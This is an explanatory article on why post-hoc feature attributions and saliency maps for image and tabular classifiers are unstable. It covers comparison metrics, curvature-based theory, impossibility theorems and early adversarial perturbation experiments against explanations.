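# Unstable explanations of AI models, and why judging them by example heatmaps is not enough

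## What attribution methods compute and how two explanations are compared

An attribution method gives each feature of an input a score for how much it mattered to one of a trained machine-learning model's outputs. The features can be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a table. For images, people usually draw the scores over the picture as a heatmap, or saliency map. These explanations are post-hoc, meaning that they come after training and don't change the model. Engineers use them to debug models, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a suggested diagnosis. But many attribution methods return quite different scores after a change that shouldn't matter.

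Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, give an example with ResNet, a widely used image-recognition network. They searched among very slightly altered copies of a dog photograph for the one whose saliency map changed most relative to the size of the alteration. The copy they found is mostly indistinguishable from the original to the human eye. ResNet classifies both as a bull mastiff, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the two saliency maps differ sharply. Because the search was for the worst case, the example shows that such a copy exists, but not how often ordinary noise would have the same effect. Still, a person who saw only the first map could not have known from it that the second was possible.

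A perturbation is a change to the input, like the one in the dog photograph. It is prediction-preserving if the predicted class stays the same. The map can still change under such a perturbation, and what the scores represent helps explain why.

### The main attribution methods

In the formulas below, x is the input, xᵢ is its i-th feature, f(x) is the score the model gives to the class in question, and φᵢ is the attribution of feature i.

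The earliest gradient-based method is the plain gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where every pixel has one fixed weight and the size of the weight is a fair measure of the pixel's importance. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, so they approximated it near the given image by a linear function, whose weights are the derivatives of the class score:

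φᵢ = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|

A gradient saliency map assigns each pixel the rate at which the class score changes when that pixel changes by a tiny amount. For colour images, each pixel gets the largest of its three channel values. The whole map takes one backward pass through the network, so the method needs very little computation.

Changing an input slightly may not reveal its effect on the output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though the output is 1 and only x could have produced it.

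Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, multiplied the gradient by the input, originally as a way to get better-looking maps:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Gradient times input estimates how much the score would fall if feature i were set to zero, assuming the slope at x stays constant over that change. (In the toy model the slope is not constant, and the attribution at x = 2 is still 0.) Multiplying by the input changes what the scores mean as well as how they look. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. If the investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the total is $115,000. The gradients are 1.05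 and 10, which rank the second investment first. Gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000, which rank the first investment first. Both rankings are correct. The investor would use the gradient to decide where to put the next dollar and the product to see how much of the $115,000 came from each investment.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with the flat region by looking at more than one point. It requires a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of features, such as a black image:

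φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so the attribution is feature i's share of the change in score between the two. In the toy model, with baseline 0 and input x = 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the attributions add up to approximately f(x) − f(x′).

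The user has to choose the baseline, and the choice can greatly affect the scores. The formula gives a score of zero to any pixel that equals its baseline value, so with a black baseline a black pixel can never count as important, even if the model relies on it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that puts these methods into one notation, works through the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature a score of ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, because only the second feature differs from the baseline. Both results are correct, because each compares the input with a different baseline.

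Grad-CAM leaves the pixels alone and works on a late layer of a convolutional network, the usual type of image network before transformers. Such a layer produces a stack of small grids, the feature maps, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern turns up, perhaps an ear or a stripe. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first weight each feature map Aᵏ by the average gradient of the class score over its Z cells, then add the maps up and cut off everything below zero:

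αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ over cells (i, j) of ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Each cell in a Grad-CAM heatmap holds the weighted amount of evidence for the class at that place. Setting negative values to zero removes places whose activity lowers the class score, which often belong to another object. For VGG and AlexNet, two standard networks of the time, the heatmap has 14 × 14 cells, and software stretches it over the image. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels. The map is therefore coarse and smooth by construction, which matters when comparing it with a map that has a separate score for every pixel.

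Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, need no gradients at all. Their method, LIME, treats the model as a black box and works in these steps:

1. It cuts the input into parts a person can recognise. In a text these are words, and in an image they are superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes random variations z of the input with some of the parts missing. A missing superpixel turns grey.
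3. It runs the model on every variation.
4. It fits a linear model g to the results by minimising Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² over the samples, where z′ is the list of ones and zeros recording which parts z keeps.

The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) makes variations count more the closer they are to the original, where D is the distance between the two. LIME also caps the number of parts to keep the explanation short. Each part's score is its coefficient in g, which is roughly how much its presence adds to the class probability for inputs close to this one. LIME generates the variations at random, so a second run on the same model and image starts from different samples. Dividing the image into parts also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that recognises "retro" photographs by their sepia tone, which no selection of superpixels can explain.

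SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In the version of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the features are the players, and the payoff v(S) is the output one should expect from the model when only the features in the set S are known. For a set N of d features,

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

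The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature i in a random order. The second is the change in the expected output when i is added to the features in S. The attribution of feature i is therefore the average change in the expected output when i is added, taken over all possible orders of the features. The attributions of all the features add up to the difference between f(x) and the model's average output.

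SHAP gives yet another answer for the investor. Suppose the average customer holds 60,000 dollars in the first investment and 2,000 in the second. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its difference from the average. The first investment therefore scores 1.05 × 40,000 = 42,000, and the second scores 10 × (−1,000) = −10,000. The second score is negative because this investor holds less of that investment than the average customer. The scores add up to 32,000, the difference between the investor's 115,000 and the average customer's 83,000.

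The exact formula needs v(S) for all 2ᵈ subsets, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible beyond about 20 features. Programs estimate the values by sampling instead. The simplest way is to draw M random orders of the features and average what feature i adds in each. The variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/M, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, reaches similar accuracy with fewer runs of the model. Like LIME, it fits a linear model, but it uses the one set of sample weights that makes the coefficients equal the Shapley values. These weights are largest for samples that keep nearly all or nearly none of the features. With five features, a sample that keeps one has a weight of 0.20, and a sample that keeps two has a weight of about 0.07.

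Computing v(S) also requires choosing how to fill in the features treated as unknown. One option draws their values from the data regardless of the known features, and another draws only values consistent with the known ones. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two options agree only when the features are independent. Features in loan data rarely would be, since income and loan size tend to rise together, and the first option then runs the model on implausible applicants.

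Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy completeness but can disagree even on simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). On the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so integrated gradients assigns it the whole change of 1. In the Shapley calculation, whichever feature is added first changes nothing and the second raises the output by 1, so averaging over both orders gives each feature ½. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

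Experiments often use variants of these methods. GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two others. SmoothGrad makes N copies of the input, adds random noise to each and averages their maps. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative entries to zero each time the backward pass goes through a ReLU, the max(0, z) step inside most image networks.

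### Stability, faithfulness and plausibility

Stability is how much an explanation stays the same when something that should not matter changes, such as a little noise in the input, the random seed or a retraining of the model. Many papers call it robustness. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how right it looks to a person. An explanation can lack any one of these and have the other two.

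A lending model might set its risk score to the larger of two debt ratios, one for the applicant's mortgage and one for credit cards. If the mortgage ratio is 0.61 and the card ratio is 0.60, the gradient puts all the weight on the mortgage. Swapping the two values moves all the weight to the cards, even though each ratio changes by only 0.01 and the score stays at 0.61. The explanations are therefore unstable, but each is faithful, because only the larger ratio affects the score near that input, and a loan officer would accept either as a sensible reason.

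When a model is itself erratic, whether to count instability against an explanation depends on what the explanation is for, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discuss. Someone tracing a fault in the model probably wants the explanation to show every quirk. Someone trying to learn about the thing the model predicts needs the features that stay important across neighbouring inputs, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think an explanation for this purpose may even have to be more stable than the model.

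An edge detector fails only on faithfulness. It marks sharp transitions in a picture, so on a photograph of a dog it outlines the dog. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the outline can coincide with what appears relevant to the prediction, and a viewer may take it for an explanation. Small changes to the photograph that preserve its outlines hardly affect the result. But the detector does not use the model, so its output cannot contain any information about how the model reached its prediction. A map that always highlights the middle of the picture would also explain nothing, even though it would be perfectly stable and often look plausible, because photographers tend to put the subject there. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) likewise warn about their own stability benchmark that a perfectly stable method may systematically point at irrelevant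 features.

A well-known example from the LIME paper shows how an implausible explanation can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and is right on 94% of held-out posts. The explanation for one prediction included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. The classifier had learned a quirk of the training data, where "Posting" occurs in 22% of the examples and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. An explanation that listed these words on every run would be stable and faithful, and it would be valuable because the out-of-place words reveal the quirk. Anyone who picks explanation methods by how sensible their output seems would tend to reject it.

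### Comparing two explanations by eye and by number

Qualitative evaluation means judging a method by looking at example explanations. In a paper, it usually consists of one figure and a sentence about which method's heatmaps look best. The figure has a row for each of a few images and a column for each of a few methods, with a heatmap in every cell. Shrikumar and colleagues include such a figure, with columns for the original picture, the gradient, gradient times input and their own method, DeepLIFT. Sundararajan and colleagues compare their method, integrated gradients, with gradient times input on a handful of photographs and judge their own maps "better at reflecting distinctive features of the input image".

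When a heatmap looks odd, it is hard to find out whether the method failed or the model really used odd features. Ancona and colleagues think this difficulty is why evaluation so often ends with inspection. They object that people will then favour methods whose output matches their expectations over methods that may be closer to the model's behaviour. Drawing choices also affect how heatmaps compare. In the figure by Shrikumar and colleagues, the gradient column shows absolute values while the other two show only positive scores, so some of the visible difference between the columns may come from the plotting.

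Quantitative evaluation computes a defined score over many inputs instead of relying on looking at example heatmaps. Researchers have designed some scores specifically for stability, but most comparisons of two explanations use rank correlation, top-k overlap or structural similarity.

Rank correlation, in Spearman's version, ignores the sizes of the scores and compares the order in which two explanations put the features. It runs from −1 for exactly reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Without ties, the formula for n features is

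ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i. When the scores have signs, one can rank them as they are or rank their absolute values, and the two can give opposite results. If every score keeps its size and flips its sign, the rank correlation is 1 with absolute values and −1 without. Adebayo and colleagues report both.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k most important features that the two explanations have in common, so it counts only the features that a reader would notice.

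Suppose an explanation of a loan decision has five scores, and after a small change to the input the scores come out differently:

| Feature | Score before | Rank | Score after | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 0.10 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 0.15 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 3 | 0.30 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0.10 | 4 | 0.40 | 1 | 9 |
| E | 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0. The top two features were A and B and are now D and C, so the top-2 overlap is also 0. An applicant who asked for the two main reasons would now get two new ones. The overlap depends heavily on the choice of k. For the same pair of explanations, the top-3 overlap is 2 out of 3, and the top-4 overlap is 4 out of 4.

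The third measure, structural similarity or SSIM, is meant for pictures. It slides a small window over both heatmaps and compares, at each position, their mean brightness μ, their variance σ² and the covariance σ₁₂ between them:

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)]

The first factor in the numerator and denominator measures whether the two patches are equally bright, and the second whether they have the same contrast and pattern. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by a number close to zero. The final score is the average over all window positions, and identical maps get 1. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, then use a window of 11 × 11 pixels. The rescaling removes differences in overall strength, so a faint map and a vivid one with the same pattern count as equal.

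SSIM can be compared with the other two measures by treating each explanation's five scores in the table as a strip of five pixels that fits into a single window. Both strips have a mean of 0.20 and a variance of 0.017, and their covariance is −0.0055. Without the constants, SSIM is −0.0055/0.017, or about −0.32, while the rank correlation is 0. The measures capture different properties of the scores, so there is no reason to expect them to agree.

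When Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with unrelated maps of random noise, the average rank correlation and SSIM were both within 0.001 of zero. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, however, convert rank correlation to (ρ + 1)/2, so the complete lack of agreement in the table would appear as 0.5. They measure top-k overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list. This turns an overlap of one half into one third. Their k is 100 out of 150,528 values per image, less than a tenth of a percent, so a fairly small shift of the brightest spot can bring the score close to zero.

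## Theory: why nearly identical inputs can get different explanations

The lending model from the previous section is close to the simplest model that can have unstable explanations. Its risk score is the larger of two debt ratios, g(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂). The inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) both give an output of 1.00. The gradient is (1, 0) at the first input, where only x₁ affects the output, and (0, 1) at the second, where only x₂ does.

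Bringing the inputs closer together doesn't help, since (1.0001, 1.0000) and (1.0000, 1.0001) have the same two gradients. Sarpong and Commey list a property called Lipschitz stability, which requires a finite number L such that two explanations never differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs. In the original pair the gradients differ by 100 times the distance, and in the closer pair by 10,000 times, so no L is large enough. (A local version of L, estimated around one input at a time, is a common measure of stability under noise.)

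Integrated gradients has the same problem here, even though it averages gradients over many points. Along the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to (1.00, 0.99), x₁ is always larger than x₂ after the starting point, so the method attributes the entire output to x₁ and none to x₂. For (0.99, 1.00), it attributes the entire output to x₂.

Shapley values change by only 0.01 between the two inputs. If we set unknown features to zero, the output at the first input, (1.00, 0.99), is 0 with neither feature, 1.00 with x₁ alone, 0.99 with x₂ alone and 1.00 with both. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two possible orders of adding them gives x₁ a value of ½(1.00 + 0.01) = 0.505 and x₂ a value of ½(0.99 + 0) = 0.495. At the second input, (0.99, 1.00), the values are 0.495 and 0.505.

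The calculation uses only outputs of the model, and none of those outputs changes by more than 0.01 between the two inputs. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the model's output never changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs, the SHAP values change by at most 2√d · K times that distance, where d is the number of features. For the max function, K is 1 and d is 2, so the limit is 2.83 times the distance, and the actual change equals the distance. But for a photograph with 150,528 values, 2√d is about 776, so the limit allows very large changes.

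The gradient flips because the function has a kink where x₁ = x₂. One can write the function as x₂ + relu(x₁ − x₂), where relu(z) = max(0, z). Softplus is a rounded version of relu:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz))

The parameter β sets how sharp the bend is. With softplus in place of relu, the gradient for x₁ is 1/(1 + exp(−β(x₁ − x₂))), and the example comes out as follows:

| β | Gradient for x₁ at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient for x₁ at (0.99, 1.00) | Output at both inputs |
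|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5025 | 0.4975 | 1.688 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 1.064 |
| 100 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1.003 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

At β = 1 the gradient hardly changes, but it is the gradient of a noticeably different function, which outputs 1.688 where the original model outputs 1.00.

### Curvature and the number of inputs

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, give a general formula for how far a gradient moves. For a class score S(x) and a small perturbation δ,

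∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives ∂²S/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. Each entry is how fast the slope for feature i changes as feature j changes. A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient is the same everywhere. In the smoothed max function with β = 1, every entry is about 0.25 or −0.25. The step δ = (−0.01, 0.01) changes the gradient by (−0.005, 0.005), which agrees with the table.

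To find out how the number of inputs matters, Ghorbani and colleagues take a one-layer model, S(x) = a(w · x), where w is a vector of weights and a is a curved activation function. The relative change in each feature's score is

(w · δ) · a″(w · x) / a′(w · x)

An adversary can make w · δ large by moving every input value by the same small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Then w · δ is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training and preprocessing tend to keep the length of w fixed, but this sum can still grow with the number of input values. If w has length 1 and its d weights are equal in size, each has absolute value 1/√d and the sum is √d. That is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 388 for a photograph with 150,528. Changes too small to notice in any one pixel can therefore add up to a large effect on the gradient.

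The one-layer model doesn't explain how a perturbation can reorder the pixels in a map, though. In that model, the relative change is the same for every feature, so the whole map only gets stronger or weaker. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by its total before comparing maps, which removes this change entirely.

With a second layer, the order can change, because the gradient is then a weighted sum of the weight vectors of several hidden units, and a perturbation can raise one unit's share and lower another's. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues work out the case where these vectors are at right angles to each other. The step that changes the gradient most then follows a single unit's weight vector, while the step that changes the score most follows the gradient, which mixes all of them. A perturbation can therefore change an input's explanation with little effect on its score.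 In the max example, the step between the two inputs runs along the weight vector of the only relu unit, (1, −1). This step is at right angles to the average of the two gradients, (½, ½), and the output doesn't change.

The Hessian formula fails for relu networks if taken literally. These networks are made of flat pieces, so their second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks, and the formula predicts no change. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) describes the kinks geometrically, using the surface formed by all inputs that give the same output. This surface is like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is always at right angles to it. For the max function, the contour for an output of 1.00 consists of two straight lines that meet in a corner at (1, 1), where the gradient turns by 90 degrees.

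For a network with softplus activations, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λₘₐₓ| · d_g(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d_g(p, p₀)

The symbols have these meanings:

- p and p₀ are two nearby inputs on the same surface of equal output.
- h(p) is the gradient at p, rescaled to length 1. The rescaling keeps the relative importance of the pixels.
- λₘₐₓ is the largest principal curvature, a measure of how sharply the surface bends at its sharpest point near p. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r.
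- d_g(p, p₀) is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path from p to p₀ that stays on the surface.
- β is the softplus parameter.
- C is a positive constant that depends on the network's weights.

The proof first shows that the Hessian of such a network is at most β times a constant that depends on the weights. The curvature of the surface is the Hessian along the surface divided by the length of the gradient, so a lower limit on that length gives an upper limit on the curvature. Adding up how much the gradient turns along the path then gives the result. Because of the division, the bound is weakest where the gradient is close to zero.

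The max function behaves as the theorem predicts. After smoothing, the sharpest curvature of its contour is about 0.71β. With β = 1 and the two inputs 0.0141 apart, the rescaled gradient can turn by at most 0.01, and it turns by almost exactly that much. With β = 100, the contour's corner has a radius of about 0.014, roughly the distance between the inputs, and the gradient changes a lot. An actual relu corresponds to an infinite β, so the bound doesn't limit how far the gradient can turn.

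Distance along the surface also matters. On the original contour, the path around the corner is 0.02 long, while the straight-line distance is 0.014. In a deep network the surface may fold much more, so two almost identical pictures can be far apart along it.

These are upper bounds, so a large value doesn't prove that an explanation changes much. The constant C also contains products of weight sizes over many layers, which quickly grow very large. Ghorbani and colleagues derive a similar product but call the calculation "suggestive rather than conclusive", because such bounds are rarely tight. The theorem is most useful for identifying what to reduce. It suggests smoothing as a defence against manipulated explanations, and Dombrowski and colleagues find that a β of around 1 works well in practice.

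Training a model to give stable predictions doesn't necessarily reduce the curvature, because the output can stay nearly constant around an input while the slope still varies a lot. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) tried adversarial training, which teaches a model to keep its prediction when someone perturbs the input to mislead it. The saliency maps became more stable under random noise, but less stable on a measure that compares the change in the map with the change in the model's raw class scores. Lower is better on this measure, and for the plain gradient it rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. It also got worse on two other datasets, by about 5% and 9%.

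### Identical networks with different attributions

Curvature cannot explain every difference between attributions. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built two networks that behave identically but get different attributions from some methods.

A neuron in the first layer computes w · x + b, where b is a constant called the bias. Suppose that someone adds the same vector m to every input and subtracts w · m from the bias. The neuron then computes

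w · (x + m) + b − w · m = w · x + b

This is the same value as before. If every neuron in the first layer gets this correction, the rest of the network receives exactly what it received before. All the outputs and gradients are the same.

Kindermans and colleagues compared two networks on handwritten digits. The first used pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the second used −1 for black to 0 for white. The plain gradient gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input gave different ones. It gives a score of zero to any pixel whose value is zero, which means black pixels in the first network and white pixels in the second. So for a white digit on a black background, it can highlight only the digit in the first network, and only the background and the digit's grey edges in the second.

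Integrated gradients also changed when the baseline was zero in both networks, but not when it was a black image, because the value for black shifted with the data. A shift that differs from pixel to pixel can still change the attributions with a black baseline, because Kindermans and colleagues fill the black image with a single value, the lowest pixel value in the data. They drew a cat by hand and computed the shift m that would make it appear in the gradient-times-input map of a chosen digit. Even after they limited the shift to keep the digit visible, the maps from gradient times input and from integrated gradients with either baseline showed a cat.

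With integrated gradients, a user who knows m can fix this by adding it to the baseline as well, which makes the attributions identical. So the example is mainly a warning against treating a number such as zero as the absence of a feature without checking what it stands for in the data. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data to cancel the shift would fix many of the methods, but they don't regard this as a systematic solution, since other transformations could still cause problems. Smoothing doesn't help, because SmoothGrad is sensitive to the shift whenever the underlying method is.

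### What complete and linear attributions cannot reveal

In the max example, Shapley values are more stable than the gradient but less accurate about the effects of small changes. At (1.00, 0.99) they are 0.505 and 0.495, which suggests that the two features matter about equally. But raising x₁ by 0.005 raises the output by 0.005, while raising x₂ by 0.005 has no effect, as the gradient correctly indicates.

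Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is general. Their theorems cover SHAP, integrated gradients and any other method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear, by their definition, if when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

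With a single feature, completeness alone is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that a lender's model uses only income, on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the applicant has 1. Two possible models give these approval scores:

| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The attribution of income is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 in both models. Earning more would help the applicant under model A but hurt under model B, so no one can tell the models apart from the attribution alone. Linearity extends the argument to many features, since one can build models that depend on only one feature.

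Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a statistical test. The user sees an attribution and must decide which of two behaviours the model has near the input, for example whether its output rises or falls with income. Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting the second. Both refer to the worst case over all models under consideration. For any complete and linear method,

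specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Random guessing does equally well. Someone who ignores the attribution and picks the second behaviour 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood, and that the class of models is rich enough to behave in any chosen way near the input and to follow simple piecewise-linear shapes elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

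Because a worst case over all possible networks doesn't show that attributions fail for the networks people train, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions could predict the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result is probably weaker evidence against SHAP than against the other methods, because the test changed single pixels, while the software estimated SHAP values by blocking out groups of pixels.

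The theorems leave several options open. For a linear model, most methods give the right answer. The gradient reliably detects whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change in one feature, which SHAP and integrated gradients cannot guarantee even for such small changes. Another option is to run the model on altered inputs instead of computing attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model whose output changes no faster than its input, and ask whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials have a 92% chance of finding such an effect if only one feature varies. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and they estimate about 20,000 for ten pixels together.

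Another impossibility theorem concerns stability directly. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, study recourse, meaning advice on how to change an input to get a better decision. Their example is an automatic check that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Darkening the background works if it is already slightly darker than the person, and lightening it works if it is slightly lighter. An explanation that changes continuously between these two pieces of advice has to pass through zero, where it gives no advice even though either change would help.

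Fokkema and colleagues prove that for any reasonable definition of the user's goal, there is a continuous model for which every attribution method has this problem. They expect it in most non-trivial models. If forced to choose, they would give up stability rather than recourse, since recourse is the purpose of such an explanation. They also suggest listing all the changes that would work, because such a list can vary smoothly where a single recommendation has to jump. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a related conflict for models retrained on correlated features.

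### Whether the model or the method is at fault

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that saliency maps are unstable because the network itself is fragile, not because the methods are broken. They write that a gradient map is "doing what it is supposed to do". It measures how sensitive the network is at one exact input, and it is correct both before and after the perturbation.

The max example supports them, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both exactly right. A theorem in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) also supports them, for models whose output jumps, such as decision trees. If a tiny change in the input can change the output a lot, and very different outputs must have clearly different explanations, then the explanation has to jump too. Khan and colleagues also found in experiments that smoother models had more stable explanations.

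The max function's output never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs, so "fragile" describes it poorly. Its slope does jump, but some methods, such as Shapley values, don't depend on the slope at a single point and are stable on this function. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME for continuous features satisfy Lipschitz stability for any model with a bounded gradient. For a given change in the input, the limit on how much the explanation can change is proportional to the largest gradient divided by σ, the standard deviation of the added noise. With σ = 0.1, SmoothGrad's score for x₁ in the max example goes from about 0.53 to 0.47, while the plain gradient goes from 1 to 0. The guarantee is for an average over unlimited noisy copies,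 and a real run uses a limited number. In the experiment by Kindermans and colleagues, the model cannot be the cause of the different explanations, because the two networks behave identically.

Even when the network causes the instability, the user still has to decide what to do with two conflicting maps. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola distinguish between debugging a model and learning about what it predicts, and the choice of map depends on which the user is doing. In their example, an image classifier relies partly on the object and partly on background noise, and the noise matters for some images but not others. An engineer debugging the classifier should see the noisy pixels, even if they disappear from the map of a nearly identical image, and a smoothed map could hide them. Someone studying the objects should want a stable map that leaves the noise out.

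A doctor is often in this second position. Ghorbani and colleagues describe two scans that look the same and are both classified as malignant by a model, but whose maps highlight different regions. If the doctor is choosing where to take a biopsy, knowing that both gradients are correct doesn't help much. Smoothing might make the maps highlight the same region, but the doctor would probably also want to know that the model's own sensitivity had shifted between regions.

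The better explanation for a loan applicant can depend on how large a change they need. The earlier applicant has debt ratios of 0.61 for the mortgage and 0.60 for the cards. If they only need to lower the score by 0.01, reducing the mortgage is enough, so the gradient, which puts all the weight on the mortgage, is the better explanation. To reach a score of 0.56, they have to reduce both debts, so the Shapley values of 0.31 and 0.30 are more useful.

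## Attack experiments: small changes designed to alter the explanation

If an explanation can change while the prediction stays the same, a program can search for the perturbation that changes it most. Ghorbani and colleagues set up this search in 2017, in a paper that appeared at a conference in 2019. For an input x with attribution I(x), they look for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ))

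subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input value i, and the same predicted class for x + δ as for x

D measures how different two attributions are, and ε limits how much any single input value can change. The attack must keep the prediction the same, unlike earlier attacks on neural networks, which were meant to change it.

The program starts from the original image and takes 300 small steps. At each step it computes how D would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases D, and pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit. Of the versions that the network still puts in the original class, it returns the one whose explanation changed most. For the gradient method, the direction of each step depends on second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a relu network. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore compute the steps on a copy of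 the network with softplus in place of relu, then check that the result also works on the original network.

### The first attacks, 2017

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The model was SqueezeNet, a small image network. They explained its predictions with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input.

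They used three versions of D. The top-k attack reduces the share of the attribution on the k pixels that were originally most important. The centre-of-mass attack moves the heatmap's centre as far as possible. The targeted attack concentrates the attribution in a region the attacker chooses. In one example, the network correctly recognises a trailer truck before and after the attack, but afterwards all three explanation methods highlight a cloud above the truck.

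For comparison, Ghorbani and colleagues also moved every pixel up or down by ε at random. With ε = 8, about 3% of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 255, the maps before and after shared fewer than 30% of their 1,000 most important pixels on average for all three methods. Two unrelated maps of about 50,000 pixels would share only about 2%. The random noise rearranged small pockets of importance but didn't substantially change the overall shape of the map. The designed attacks had a much larger effect, and the centre-of-mass attack changed the look of the maps most. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

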